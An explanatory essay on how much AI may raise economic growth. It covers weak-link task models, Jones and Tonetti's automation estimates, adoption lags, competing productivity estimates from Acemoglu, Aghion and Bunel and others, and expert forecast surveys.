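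If spending of this size rises by half in a year and half of the extra money goes to imported chips and servers, the increase adds 1.31 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.33 percentage points, to growth. The real calculation is messier, because these companies also build abroad and spend on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The building boom also has indirect effects, for instance when electricians spend their higher wages.

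Construction affects output per hour much less, because electricians and builders add hours as well as output. The 2.1 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to any gains from using AI. But strong demand can also raise output per hour for a while, if firms serve more customers with their existing staff. The extra capital in data centres already running can raise it too.

The gains from using AI would appear in the industries that buy it. *Mind the Gap* reports that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. Because the pattern also holds in Europe, the American building boom is a less likely explanation. But Bick and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference, and industries such as software and finance might have improved faster even without AI.

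The two kinds of growth would also respond differently to a slowdown in investment. If technology companies kept spending the same amount each year, data-centre construction would stop adding to GDP growth, and if they spent less, construction would reduce growth. Firms that had already learned to save time with AI would continue to do so as long as they could still afford the service.

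## Why the tasks AI cannot do hold back output

Even if every firm in the country started using AI tomorrow for everything it can do, output would still depend on the work AI can't do. A builder with instant drawings, contracts and cost estimates still has to wait for the bricklayers. This limit is therefore separate from slow adoption. Economists use the term "weak link" for a task that is essential to production.

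In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal called an O-ring turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of economic development, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to AI. A desktop computer gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the owner isn't 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

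### Output as an average of tasks

The usual way to write this down treats total output as a kind of average of what each task produces:

output = (w₁ × x₁^r + w₂ × x₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x₁ is how much of the first task gets done, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, r is negative and a very large x adds almost nothing to the sum, so output depends mainly on the scarcest tasks.

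With σ at 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

output = 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + …)

Average speed on a journey works the same way. A driver who covers half the distance instantly still needs the usual time for the other half, so the average speed only doubles. If all tasks have equal weight and start at one unit each, and the inputs to the other tasks stay fixed, improving some of them multiplies output as follows:

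| Share of tasks improved | Ten times better | Better without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Most of the gain in output comes from perfecting the later tasks. Perfecting the first half adds one unit, and perfecting the next 40 per cent adds eight.

Holding inputs fixed is a strict assumption, because workers whose tasks disappear can move to other tasks. If machines fully took over half the tasks, and everyone who had done them worked just as well in the other half, the output of the remaining tasks would also double and total output would quadruple. But a redundant translator can't quickly become an electrician, so the fixed-input figures are closer to what would happen in the short run.

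The formula also implies that making a task worse affects output more than making it better by the same factor. With ten equal tasks, making one of them ten times better raises output by about 10 per cent, but cutting one to a tenth of its normal level lowers output by 47 per cent. Jones warns that AI's harms could therefore arrive before its large benefits, for example if someone used a model with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system.

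### What unlimited software would be worth

Nobody has a list of every task in the economy with its weight, but statisticians do record what people pay for things. In a competitive market, a task's share of total spending, s, equals its term in the sum multiplied by output. With σ at 0.5,

s = (w₁/x₁) × output, so w₁/x₁ = s/output

If the task becomes unlimited, that term disappears. The sum was 1/output and is now (1 − s)/output, so

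new output / old output = 1/(1 − s)

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP once, by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 per cent. More generally, GDP would be multiplied by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where s is software's share of GDP and σ is the elasticity. The gain would be about 0.9 per cent if σ is 0.3 and about 6 per cent if σ is 0.75.

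The 2 per cent is a rough figure based on the publishing industries, which include software companies, so it leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers. It also excludes new uses of software. If better software helps engineers build bricklaying robots, for example, the gain comes from the bricklaying and may be much larger.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the rule to everything a remote worker with a computer could do. They put the pay for such work at a third of GDP and σ at 0.3. If AI could do an unlimited amount of this work, GDP would rise by about 19 per cent, a large gain but far less than most people would guess. If the displaced office workers could all do physical jobs as well as the people already in them, the same production function would give a gain of about 48 per cent.

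The result also depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ were 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would multiply GDP by 3.4 even if nobody changed jobs, and if σ were one, the gain would have no limit. Jones and Tonetti defend their choice of σ with studies of how easily capital replaces labour. The preferred average in one review of those studies is 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than any of these, because the estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

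Their other evidence is what businesses pay for computing. If σ is below one and something gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computers are everywhere. This fits weak links well, but it doesn't determine the value of σ, because computers also took on new tasks over the same years, which pushed their share up.

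### How slow adoption makes the limit tighter

A task that AI could do but a firm still gives to a person holds back output just as much as one that AI can't do. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI could do 60 per cent of tasks, but that firms would use it for only 80 per cent of those because of legal liability and the cost of checking its work and fitting it into existing systems. Under these assumptions, AI would do 48 per cent of all tasks (0.6 × 0.8).

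With σ at 0.5 and fixed inputs, AI that does 60 per cent of tasks without limit multiplies output by 2.5. If firms use it for only four fifths of those tasks, or 48 per cent of the total, it multiplies output by 1.9. If AI improved until it could do 90 per cent of tasks and firms still used it for four fifths of them, it would multiply output by 3.6 instead of 10. The same shortfall in adoption therefore holds back output more as the technology improves.

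Output also depends on whether the gaps in AI adoption fall between firms or within them. Suppose all firms sell the same product, and four fifths of them use AI for everything it can do while the rest don't use it at all. Total output then rises 2.2 times, compared with 1.9 times if every firm leaves out a fifth of the tasks. The gain is smaller in the second case because a firm still needs the work of its slow departments, whereas customers can switch from slow firms to fast ones. American businesses in 2026 are closer to the second case, since most of those using AI have it in three functions or fewer.

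### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti studied how much weak links have mattered in the past by working out how much of American productivity growth came from automation. The main results here come from version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, which they marked as preliminary. They issued a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November.

In the model, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because the firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. If a machine's productivity rises 3.6 per cent a year faster than a worker's, it does the task at half the worker's cost about 20 years after the switch.

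This gives a simple equation:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti put baseline growth at no more than −0.1 per cent a year, which implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. They find it plausible that people hardly improved. A graduate today with no computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950, and the official data already adjust for longer schooling.

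They then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving at the same pace. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost. TFP actually rose to about 2.4 times its 1950 level, but without further automation it would have risen by only about 12 per cent. Machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero, rather than 42 per cent, and further improvements to them would hardly have mattered. The calculation leaves out how inventors would have responded. They would probably have put less effort into machines that nobody could use for new tasks, which would have reduced growth further, but more into helping people do the old tasks, which would have offset some of the loss.

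### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future, using a version of the model where automation speeds up research as well as production. More automation raises output, and part of that output pays for research that makes further automation possible. In one scenario, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in business generally. In the other, the whole economy has the 9.5-point gap found among makers of computers and electronics.

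If past trends continue, growth in income per person rises only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been with steady growth. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3 per cent to people forever.

If the economy behaves like the computer industry, simulated growth reaches 6.1 per cent in 2030 and 9.6 per cent in 2040. It then keeps accelerating, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income. AI can't create more land, for instance, as Conversable Economist points out. The date is therefore best read as the point where the model stops applying. If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the simulation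 sets at 0.5 per cent a year.

The difference between the two futures comes down to how strongly the loop feeds itself, which is roughly

feedback = (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of GDP

The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. It is 1.7 per cent in the first simulation and about 4 per cent in the second. With people improving by 0.5 per cent a year and GDP growing by 3 per cent, feedback is about 1 in the first simulation and 2 in the second. Growth accelerates without limit if feedback is above 1. A more exact value for the first simulation is 0.95, at which growth would rise very slowly towards 19 per cent a year. At 0.90, it would level off at 9 per cent. Because this small difference in feedback changes long-run growth so much, the model is much less reliable about long-run growth than about the next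 few decades.

So far the American economy has not followed the simulated fast path, which starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent. Output per hour rose by about half that rate in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

### An AI model's account of automation

The automation rate is the least certain number here. No agency has recorded which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate how automation has progressed. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. Averaged across tasks, the estimated automated share for private business rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

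An AI model can produce a smooth and plausible history from very little evidence, and the results are sensitive to errors. If the true automation rate were half as high, the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the case that machines drove growth would largely disappear. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT "the key 'weak link'" in their results.

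They had considered hiring research assistants to go through the literature instead, but that would have been a huge job, and different assistants might have applied different standards. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Checking a sample of tasks against factory records would be a better test.

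The estimates have also changed between versions. The January draft attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February seminar with the authors, attributed around half of past growth to it. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast simulation is 13 per cent in 2040, up from 9.6 per cent in March. The finding that growth accelerates slowly if automation continues at its historical pace has held up.

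### Whether the past is a guide to the pace

Critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but expect AI to remove them much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. The critic argues that σ hardly matters once people are no longer the weak link, and notes that the data in the paper being criticised end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show a break caused by recent AI.

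The effect of the automation rate on the timetable is easy to work out. If people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023, the time until they do only 5 per cent is

years = ln(19/5) / automation rate

At the historical rate of 1.7 per cent a year, reaching that point takes until about 2100. At the computer industry's 4 per cent, it takes until the mid-2050s. Reaching it by 2033 would require a rate of about 13 per cent. Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes, but the second is extreme only by historical standards. Someone who expects capable robots within a few years is assuming a rate about three times as high.

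The case for such a rate depends on extending AI's progress at software tasks to physical ones. Jones's own example of driverless cars is a reason to be cautious about doing so, since they are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after they raced across a desert in a 2005 contest. He also mentions radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

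*Bayesian Investor* accepts that some work, such as looking after people with dementia, might be hard to automate, but doesn't think industrial expansion depends on that work. But GDP includes whatever people buy. If factories made goods almost free and families spent the savings on care provided by people, care would become a large part of the economy and its slow improvement would hold down measured growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) therefore lists continued high spending on automated goods among the conditions for double-digit growth.

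*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises the model for assuming that new ideas improve machines by a fixed pattern across all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where there is most money to be made. The objection is strong because people spend more on the remaining tasks as others become cheap, which gives companies a reason to work on these weak links. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a model by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, investment flows towards those for which machines have the least data, and automation keeps advancing. But investment helps less if a task lags because customers want a person to do it, as with professional sport.

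The same essay proposes adding "digital workers", AI agents whose number grows with investment. This would change the model less than it seems to, because firms can already use capital for any task that machines do well enough, and in the model an AI agent that can replace a person is a very good machine. Digital workers would instead change how quickly tasks move from people to machines, so this objection is about the automation rate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks, again provided that automation is fast enough.

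Assuming a fixed list of tasks is another simplification. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that when machines take over part of a job, the rest can change too, because firms rearrange the work and new tasks appear. Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, so driving a tractor is a new way to till the soil. They also tried a version with new products and report many of the same predictions. Redesigning work could still loosen the limit faster than their σ implies. For example, a shop that can't automate its cashiers can ask customers to scan their own goods, which removes the weak link without a machine that does the cashier's job.

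One good argument supports using history as a guide. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet, none of which changed the long-run rate. Jones nevertheless thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disclosed in the published essay that Anthropic approached him about a job after the essay was in proofs, and he has worked there since 30 June 2026. Forecasters are similarly divided. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

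## How adoption lags change estimates of AI-driven growth

Two economists can agree on how much AI will eventually add to output and still forecast very different growth rates, because one expects firms to adopt it sooner. Suppose AI will eventually make output 30 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the gain grows in step with adoption, which follows the logistic S-curve. Then

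addition to yearly growth = 0.3 × k × share × (1 − share) / (1 + 0.3 × share)

The numerator is the output that new adoption adds in a year, and the denominator is current output. Adoption takes 4.4/k years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If that takes ten years, k is 0.44 and AI's contribution to growth peaks at about 2.9 percentage points, just before adoption reaches 50 per cent. The last three columns below count from the year adoption is at 10 per cent.

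| Years from 10 to 90 per cent adoption | Peak addition to yearly growth | Gain in output after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 points | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 1.4 points | 15% | 27% | 30% |
| 40 | 0.7 points | 7.5% | 15% | 27% |

Doubling the adoption time halves the peak boost to growth, because the same total gain is spread over twice as many years. Every path still ends with full adoption and 30 per cent more output, but with slower adoption people lose the extra output they would have had in the meantime. If output would otherwise have stayed constant, a country on the 40-year path loses 4.7 years' worth of that output compared with the ten-year path.

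A late start affects growth differently from a slow spread. If firms ignored AI for ten years and then adopted it quickly, growth would still peak at 2.9 percentage points above normal, but ten years later. The lack of an AI boost in the first decade would therefore be weak evidence about growth in the second.

The same arithmetic applies to the 19 per cent gain that Jones calculated for AI that replaces all cognitive labour. Conversable Economist expects changes of that size to take a few decades. If adoption took 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, the gain would add at most 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

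Estimates of AI-driven growth depend heavily on how adoption is measured. In American survey data, about 39 per cent of workers use generative AI for their jobs each week, and at the recent pace that share would take about 16 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If weekly use were the right measure and AI would eventually add 30 per cent to output, AI would already be adding almost 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. That would account for most of the 2.1 per cent rise in output per hour. But output per hour rose no faster than usual, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Weekly use probably overstates adoption, since AI assisted only about 6 per cent of working hours.

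### When a delay has permanent effects

Output reaches the same final level on every adoption path only if AI's effect is a one-off gain. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of gain. The gain from using AI in ordinary production ends once the whole economy has adopted it. If AI helps people produce new ideas, however, it could raise growth permanently, and in that case the economy never makes up for a delay. Suppose AI-assisted research adds one percentage point to growth every year. A country that gets this boost ten years late ends up about 10 per cent poorer than it would have been, and it stays that far behind because it then grows at the same faster rate from a lower base.

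Slow adoption in hospitals and shops would not necessarily delay the boost, because research laboratories can adopt AI before they do. But slow sales would leave AI companies with less money for research, and new ideas have to spread too. Aghion and Bunel give the example of AI systems that suggest new materials. Someone still has to test the several million candidates in a laboratory, and then manufacturers have to change their products to use the good ones.

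### Acemoglu's chain of factors

The 30 per cent in the first example was arbitrary. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) built an estimate for the next ten years from evidence on individual tasks. The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the improvement times that part's share of GDP. For example, if tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP become 10 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5 per cent.

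As Aghion and Bunel set it out, the calculation is

TFP gain over ten years = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of them worth doing with AI × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

A task is "exposed" if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a result almost ten times as large:

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
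|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of them worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The second factor, which Acemoglu puts at 23 per cent, contains the assumption about adoption. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which estimated the share of tasks for which the software would be cheaper than paying people. Aghion and Bunel object that this figure holds costs constant for a decade. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 per cent a year. At that rate they would fall to a twelfth of their starting level in ten years, and by the same study's projections about half the tasks would then be worth automating. If costs halved every year and fell to a thousandth,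 the share would reach only about 80 per cent.

Faster adoption explains only part of the difference between the two results. If Acemoglu's 23 per cent were replaced with 50 and his other figures kept, the gain would be 0.15 percentage points a year. The largest and most doubtful change is in the first factor. Acemoglu's figure is based on ratings of tasks, whereas Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent is based on ratings of the abilities each job requires. They also assume that this share of tasks is similar to the share of GDP. For the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of experiments with analysts and customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment with programmers, who gained 56 per cent, and used a later and higher figure for customer service.

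Neither calculation includes delays like those that slowed the adoption of electric motors and telephone switches. The second factor measures which tasks would be profitable to do with AI, and the formula counts all of them as converted to AI by the end of the decade. If firms had converted only half of them by then, Aghion and Bunel's estimate would fall to 0.34 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel also based an estimate on past technologies. AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points if it matched the effect of computers in the United States after 1995, and by 1.3 points if it matched that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. They assumed a lag of about thirty years, as with electricity, and counted from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so the gains would begin soon after 2024. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put them in the 2050s.

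### Later estimates

Most later estimates are higher than Acemoglu's. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD paper, added likely adoption rates and links between industries. It estimated that over ten years AI would raise annual TFP growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points and annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The labour productivity range is higher because it also reflects extra capital per worker.

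Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework industry by industry, with slow, medium and fast adoption. They estimate that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries with large finance and technology industries, such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. Within a country, fast adoption adds more than three times as much as slow adoption, a larger difference than the one between the two groups of countries.

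The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors extrapolated from recent investment in software, data and other intangible assets. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker* gives their central estimate of AI-driven growth as up to one percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. Similar AI is sold in both places, so most of the gap reflects how much firms invest in using it.

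Some estimates look further apart than they are because they cover different decades. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could add just under 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years "following widespread business adoption". Acemoglu's ten-year estimate starts immediately. If businesses take until 2035 to adopt AI widely, Goldman's forecast covers 2035 to 2045, and low growth before 2035 wouldn't contradict it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which Karger and colleagues cite, projects GDP gains of 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075, or about 0.15 points a year until 2035 and 0.05 afterwards.

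*AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied Acemoglu's framework to records of what people do with Claude and estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. These records cover real work and not just experiments, but people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at, so the savings may not carry over to the rest of their work.

The early estimates can now be checked against some evidence. Acemoglu's first three factors imply that AI saves roughly 1.2 per cent of all labour after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 12 per cent. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2 per cent of their working hours. If they are right and the time went into extra output, the gain already exceeds Acemoglu's ten-year estimate. Executives, though, reported an average productivity gain of only 0.29 per cent over three years, which is still well below it.

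### What forecasters expect

Most of these calculations assume AI about as capable as the models in the experiments. Karger and colleagues instead asked people to forecast growth based on the AI progress they expected. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, and 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

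The median forecast in all three groups was GDP growth of 2.5 per cent a year in the five years to 2030, only slightly above the recent 2.4 per cent. Yet the economists expected AI to improve a great deal. On average, they gave a 47 per cent chance of moderate progress by 2030, in which AI could complete almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and a 14 per cent chance of rapid progress, in which AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks.

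If progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7 per cent. The AI experts' median is 5.3 per cent and the accurate forecasters' is 4 per cent. Growth of 3.5 per cent would be high for a rich country, but the American economy grew by an average of about 4 per cent a year from 1951 to 1973.

The survey counted an ability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, so high prices and frequent mistakes can't explain the modest forecasts. The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven diffusion, and they pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Some expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in many industries. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, others mentioned how long it takes to build power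 plants, data centres and robot factories, or expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain.

The economists' median forecast is that generative AI will assist 10 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 40 per cent in 2050. In the rapid-progress scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 24 and 62 per cent, so they still expect people to work about three quarters of their hours without AI in 2030. Actual use was about 6 per cent of hours in mid-2026, slightly above a straight line from the survey's 2024 figure of 3.35 per cent to the 10 per cent forecast for 2030.

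### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about its effects

Karger and colleagues split the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 by source. About 84 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy accounted for 16.1 per cent, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3 per cent.

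An example shows why the last figure is so small. Suppose two economists both expect 3.3 per cent growth with rapid AI progress and 2.3 per cent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 7 per cent chance and the other 20 per cent, about the spread between the survey's lower and upper quartiles. Their growth forecasts are 2.37 and 2.50 per cent, only 0.13 points apart. If both instead expected 20 per cent growth with rapid progress, the same difference in probabilities would put their forecasts 2.3 points apart. Disagreement about the pace of progress therefore has little effect on the forecasts of people who expect AI to affect growth only modestly.

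This may reconcile the survey with Cunningham's 2025 review of published forecasts, which concluded that forecasters disagreed mainly about AI, not economics. Some of those forecasts came from people in the AI industry who expect far more capable systems than most economists do. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss the most extreme views, and that two people who chose "rapid" may have had different abilities in mind. The survey's charts of past growth may also have pulled forecasts towards the historical rate. Only about 3 per cent of the experts they contacted completed the survey.

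Disagreement about effects covers how many new jobs appear and what governments do, as well as diffusion, so the 16.1 per cent does not measure how much economists disagree about adoption speed.

Forecasts by AI researchers imply a much longer delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Taken literally, these dates imply that firms would need 69 years to use abilities that already existed. The size of this gap is not very reliable, because the wording of such questions can shift answers by ten to 15 years and the median for full automation had been 2164 a year earlier.

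### Growth models with explicit delays

Economic models can produce explosive growth because, unlike the number of human workers, the number of AI workers can increase with investment. *GATE* (2025) describes a model of this process built by the research group Epoch AI. In the model, investment pays for chips and research that let AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, some of which pays for more chips and research. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so low output on some tasks limits total output.

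Delay enters the model through the cost of investing in a hurry:

total cost = new capital + a × (new capital)² / (2 × existing capital)

The number a, measured in years, is roughly the time in which the economy could double its capital without serious extra cost. If existing capital is 100 units and a is 5, adding 10 units in a year costs 12.5, or 1.25 each, but adding 50 costs 112.5, or 2.25 each. If a is 10 instead, adding 50 costs 175. A higher a therefore makes it worth spreading construction over more years.

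Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, world output grows by more than 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. They then added three further obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50 per cent chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others. With all three, growth is 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive near full automation.

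Potlogea and Ho don't take the model's numbers literally, and they consider its default result of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 60 times what the five largest American technology companies invested that year. The model also leaves out regulation and the time firms need to adopt AI, so a task counts as automated as soon as AI can do it. But it assumes no progress in technologies other than AI, which lowers its growth estimate.

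Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, offers a simpler model in which the delay is an explicit number. Automation follows an S-curve, and growth rises from 2 per cent a year with no new automation to 18 per cent when machines do everything:

growth + 5% = 7% × (23/7)^(share of today's human tasks automated)

The 5 per cent is the yearly wear on capital. The top rate of 18 per cent comes from an earlier simulation of full automation and is an assumption, not a measurement. The formula gives the following growth rates for automation waves of different lengths:

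| Length of the automation wave | Growth in year 5 | Growth in year 10 | Growth in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 15 years | 4.4% | 12.2% | 18% |
| 30 years | 2.7% | 4.4% | 7.7% |

In Latham-Proença's central case, adoption takes 15 years, with a few years for software and AI research and about another decade for factories, power, regulation and reorganisation. If adoption took 30 years, the first five would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary period of strong growth. If automation stops at half of the tasks humans do today, growth never exceeds 7.7 per cent, however quickly firms adopt AI.

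The model's main purpose is to compare poor countries with rich ones. Poor countries automate later because their wages are low and machines cost them more to finance and run. The essay that accompanies it, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year. It would save money if it replaced a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle, but not one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The resulting lag is

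lag in years = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

A tenfold disadvantage causes a lag of about ten years when costs halve every three years, but would cause a lag of only 3.3 years if they halved every year.

Because growth stays high in this model, a lag has a lasting effect on a country's income. The ratio of its income without the lag to its income with the lag eventually reaches e^(growth boost × lag). With a boost of 16 percentage points, a ten-year lag gives a ratof e^1.6, or almost five. A five-year lag gives 2.2, and a 20-year lag gives about 25. The gap would narrow if poor countries could copy new ideas cheaply after the boom. It would widen if they never finished automating, just as many places never finished adopting electricity.

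### Comparing the assumptions

The estimates below measure different things, so the results show broad differences and not an exact ranking.

| Estimate | What AI can do | Speed of adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Save 27% of labour costs on a fifth of GDP | 23% of those tasks within ten years | 0.07 points of TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Save 40% of labour costs on 60% of GDP | Half of those tasks within ten years | 0.68 points of TFP growth a year |
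| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | Gains found in existing studies | Slow to fast over ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year |
| Goldman Sachs | Replace up to a quarter of current work | Already widespread when the ten years begin | Just under 1.5 points of labour productivity growth a year |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' overall view | Most likely moderate progress by 2030 | 10% of working hours in 2030, 40% in 2050 | GDP growth of 2.5% in 2030 and 2050 |
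| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | Surpass people at most tasks by 2030 | 24% of working hours in 2030, 62% in 2050 | GDP growth of 3.5% in 2050 |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | Any task, given enough computing power | Immediate once AI can do a task | Growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated |
| Potlogea and Ho, three extra obstacles | The same | Immediate, but with less investment and no job changes | Growth of 12% with 40% of tasks automated |
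| Latham-Proença | Eventually every task | 15 years | Growth of 18% after 15 years |

The economists' rapid scenario and the two growth models assume AI of broadly similar ability but give very different growth rates. An ordinary adoption lag isn't enough to explain the difference. In Latham-Proença's formula, even a 30-year adoption wave starting in 2030 would bring growth of about 12 per cent by 2050. The economists' forecast of 3.5 per cent corresponds to machines having taken over only about 16 per cent of the tasks people do now. Someone who accepts both rapid progress and that forecast must therefore expect either that firms will leave most of AI's abilities unused for twenty years, or that weak links will hold back output more than they do in this formula, where the elasticity of substitution is one.

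## Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Some of the reasons electric motors, tractors and steam engines spread slowly barely apply to AI. A firm can start using AI without buying machinery, and AI may be able to do part of the work of integrating itself into the firm. If established firms still adopt AI slowly, new companies could use it to take their customers, or output could grow in industries that hardly exist yet.

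### Instant access and slow use

A manufacturer who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas a law firm in 2026 can rent AI through the computers it already has. This almost eliminates the cost of owning new equipment, which kept many old machines in use. There is also some historical evidence for faster adoption. The internet reached the average country only six years after its starting date, and ChatGPT later reached 100 million users in about two months.

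Narayanan and Kapoor reply that all this is about availability, while adoption means use. In their 2025 essay, they accept that AI methods may improve very quickly. They describe computing as a ladder on which each step reduces the effort a programmer needs for a new task. Machine learning let programmers collect examples instead of writing rules, and language models then made a translation app almost trivial to build. Someone who extends that trend might expect that AI will eventually do any job as soon as a firm switches it on.

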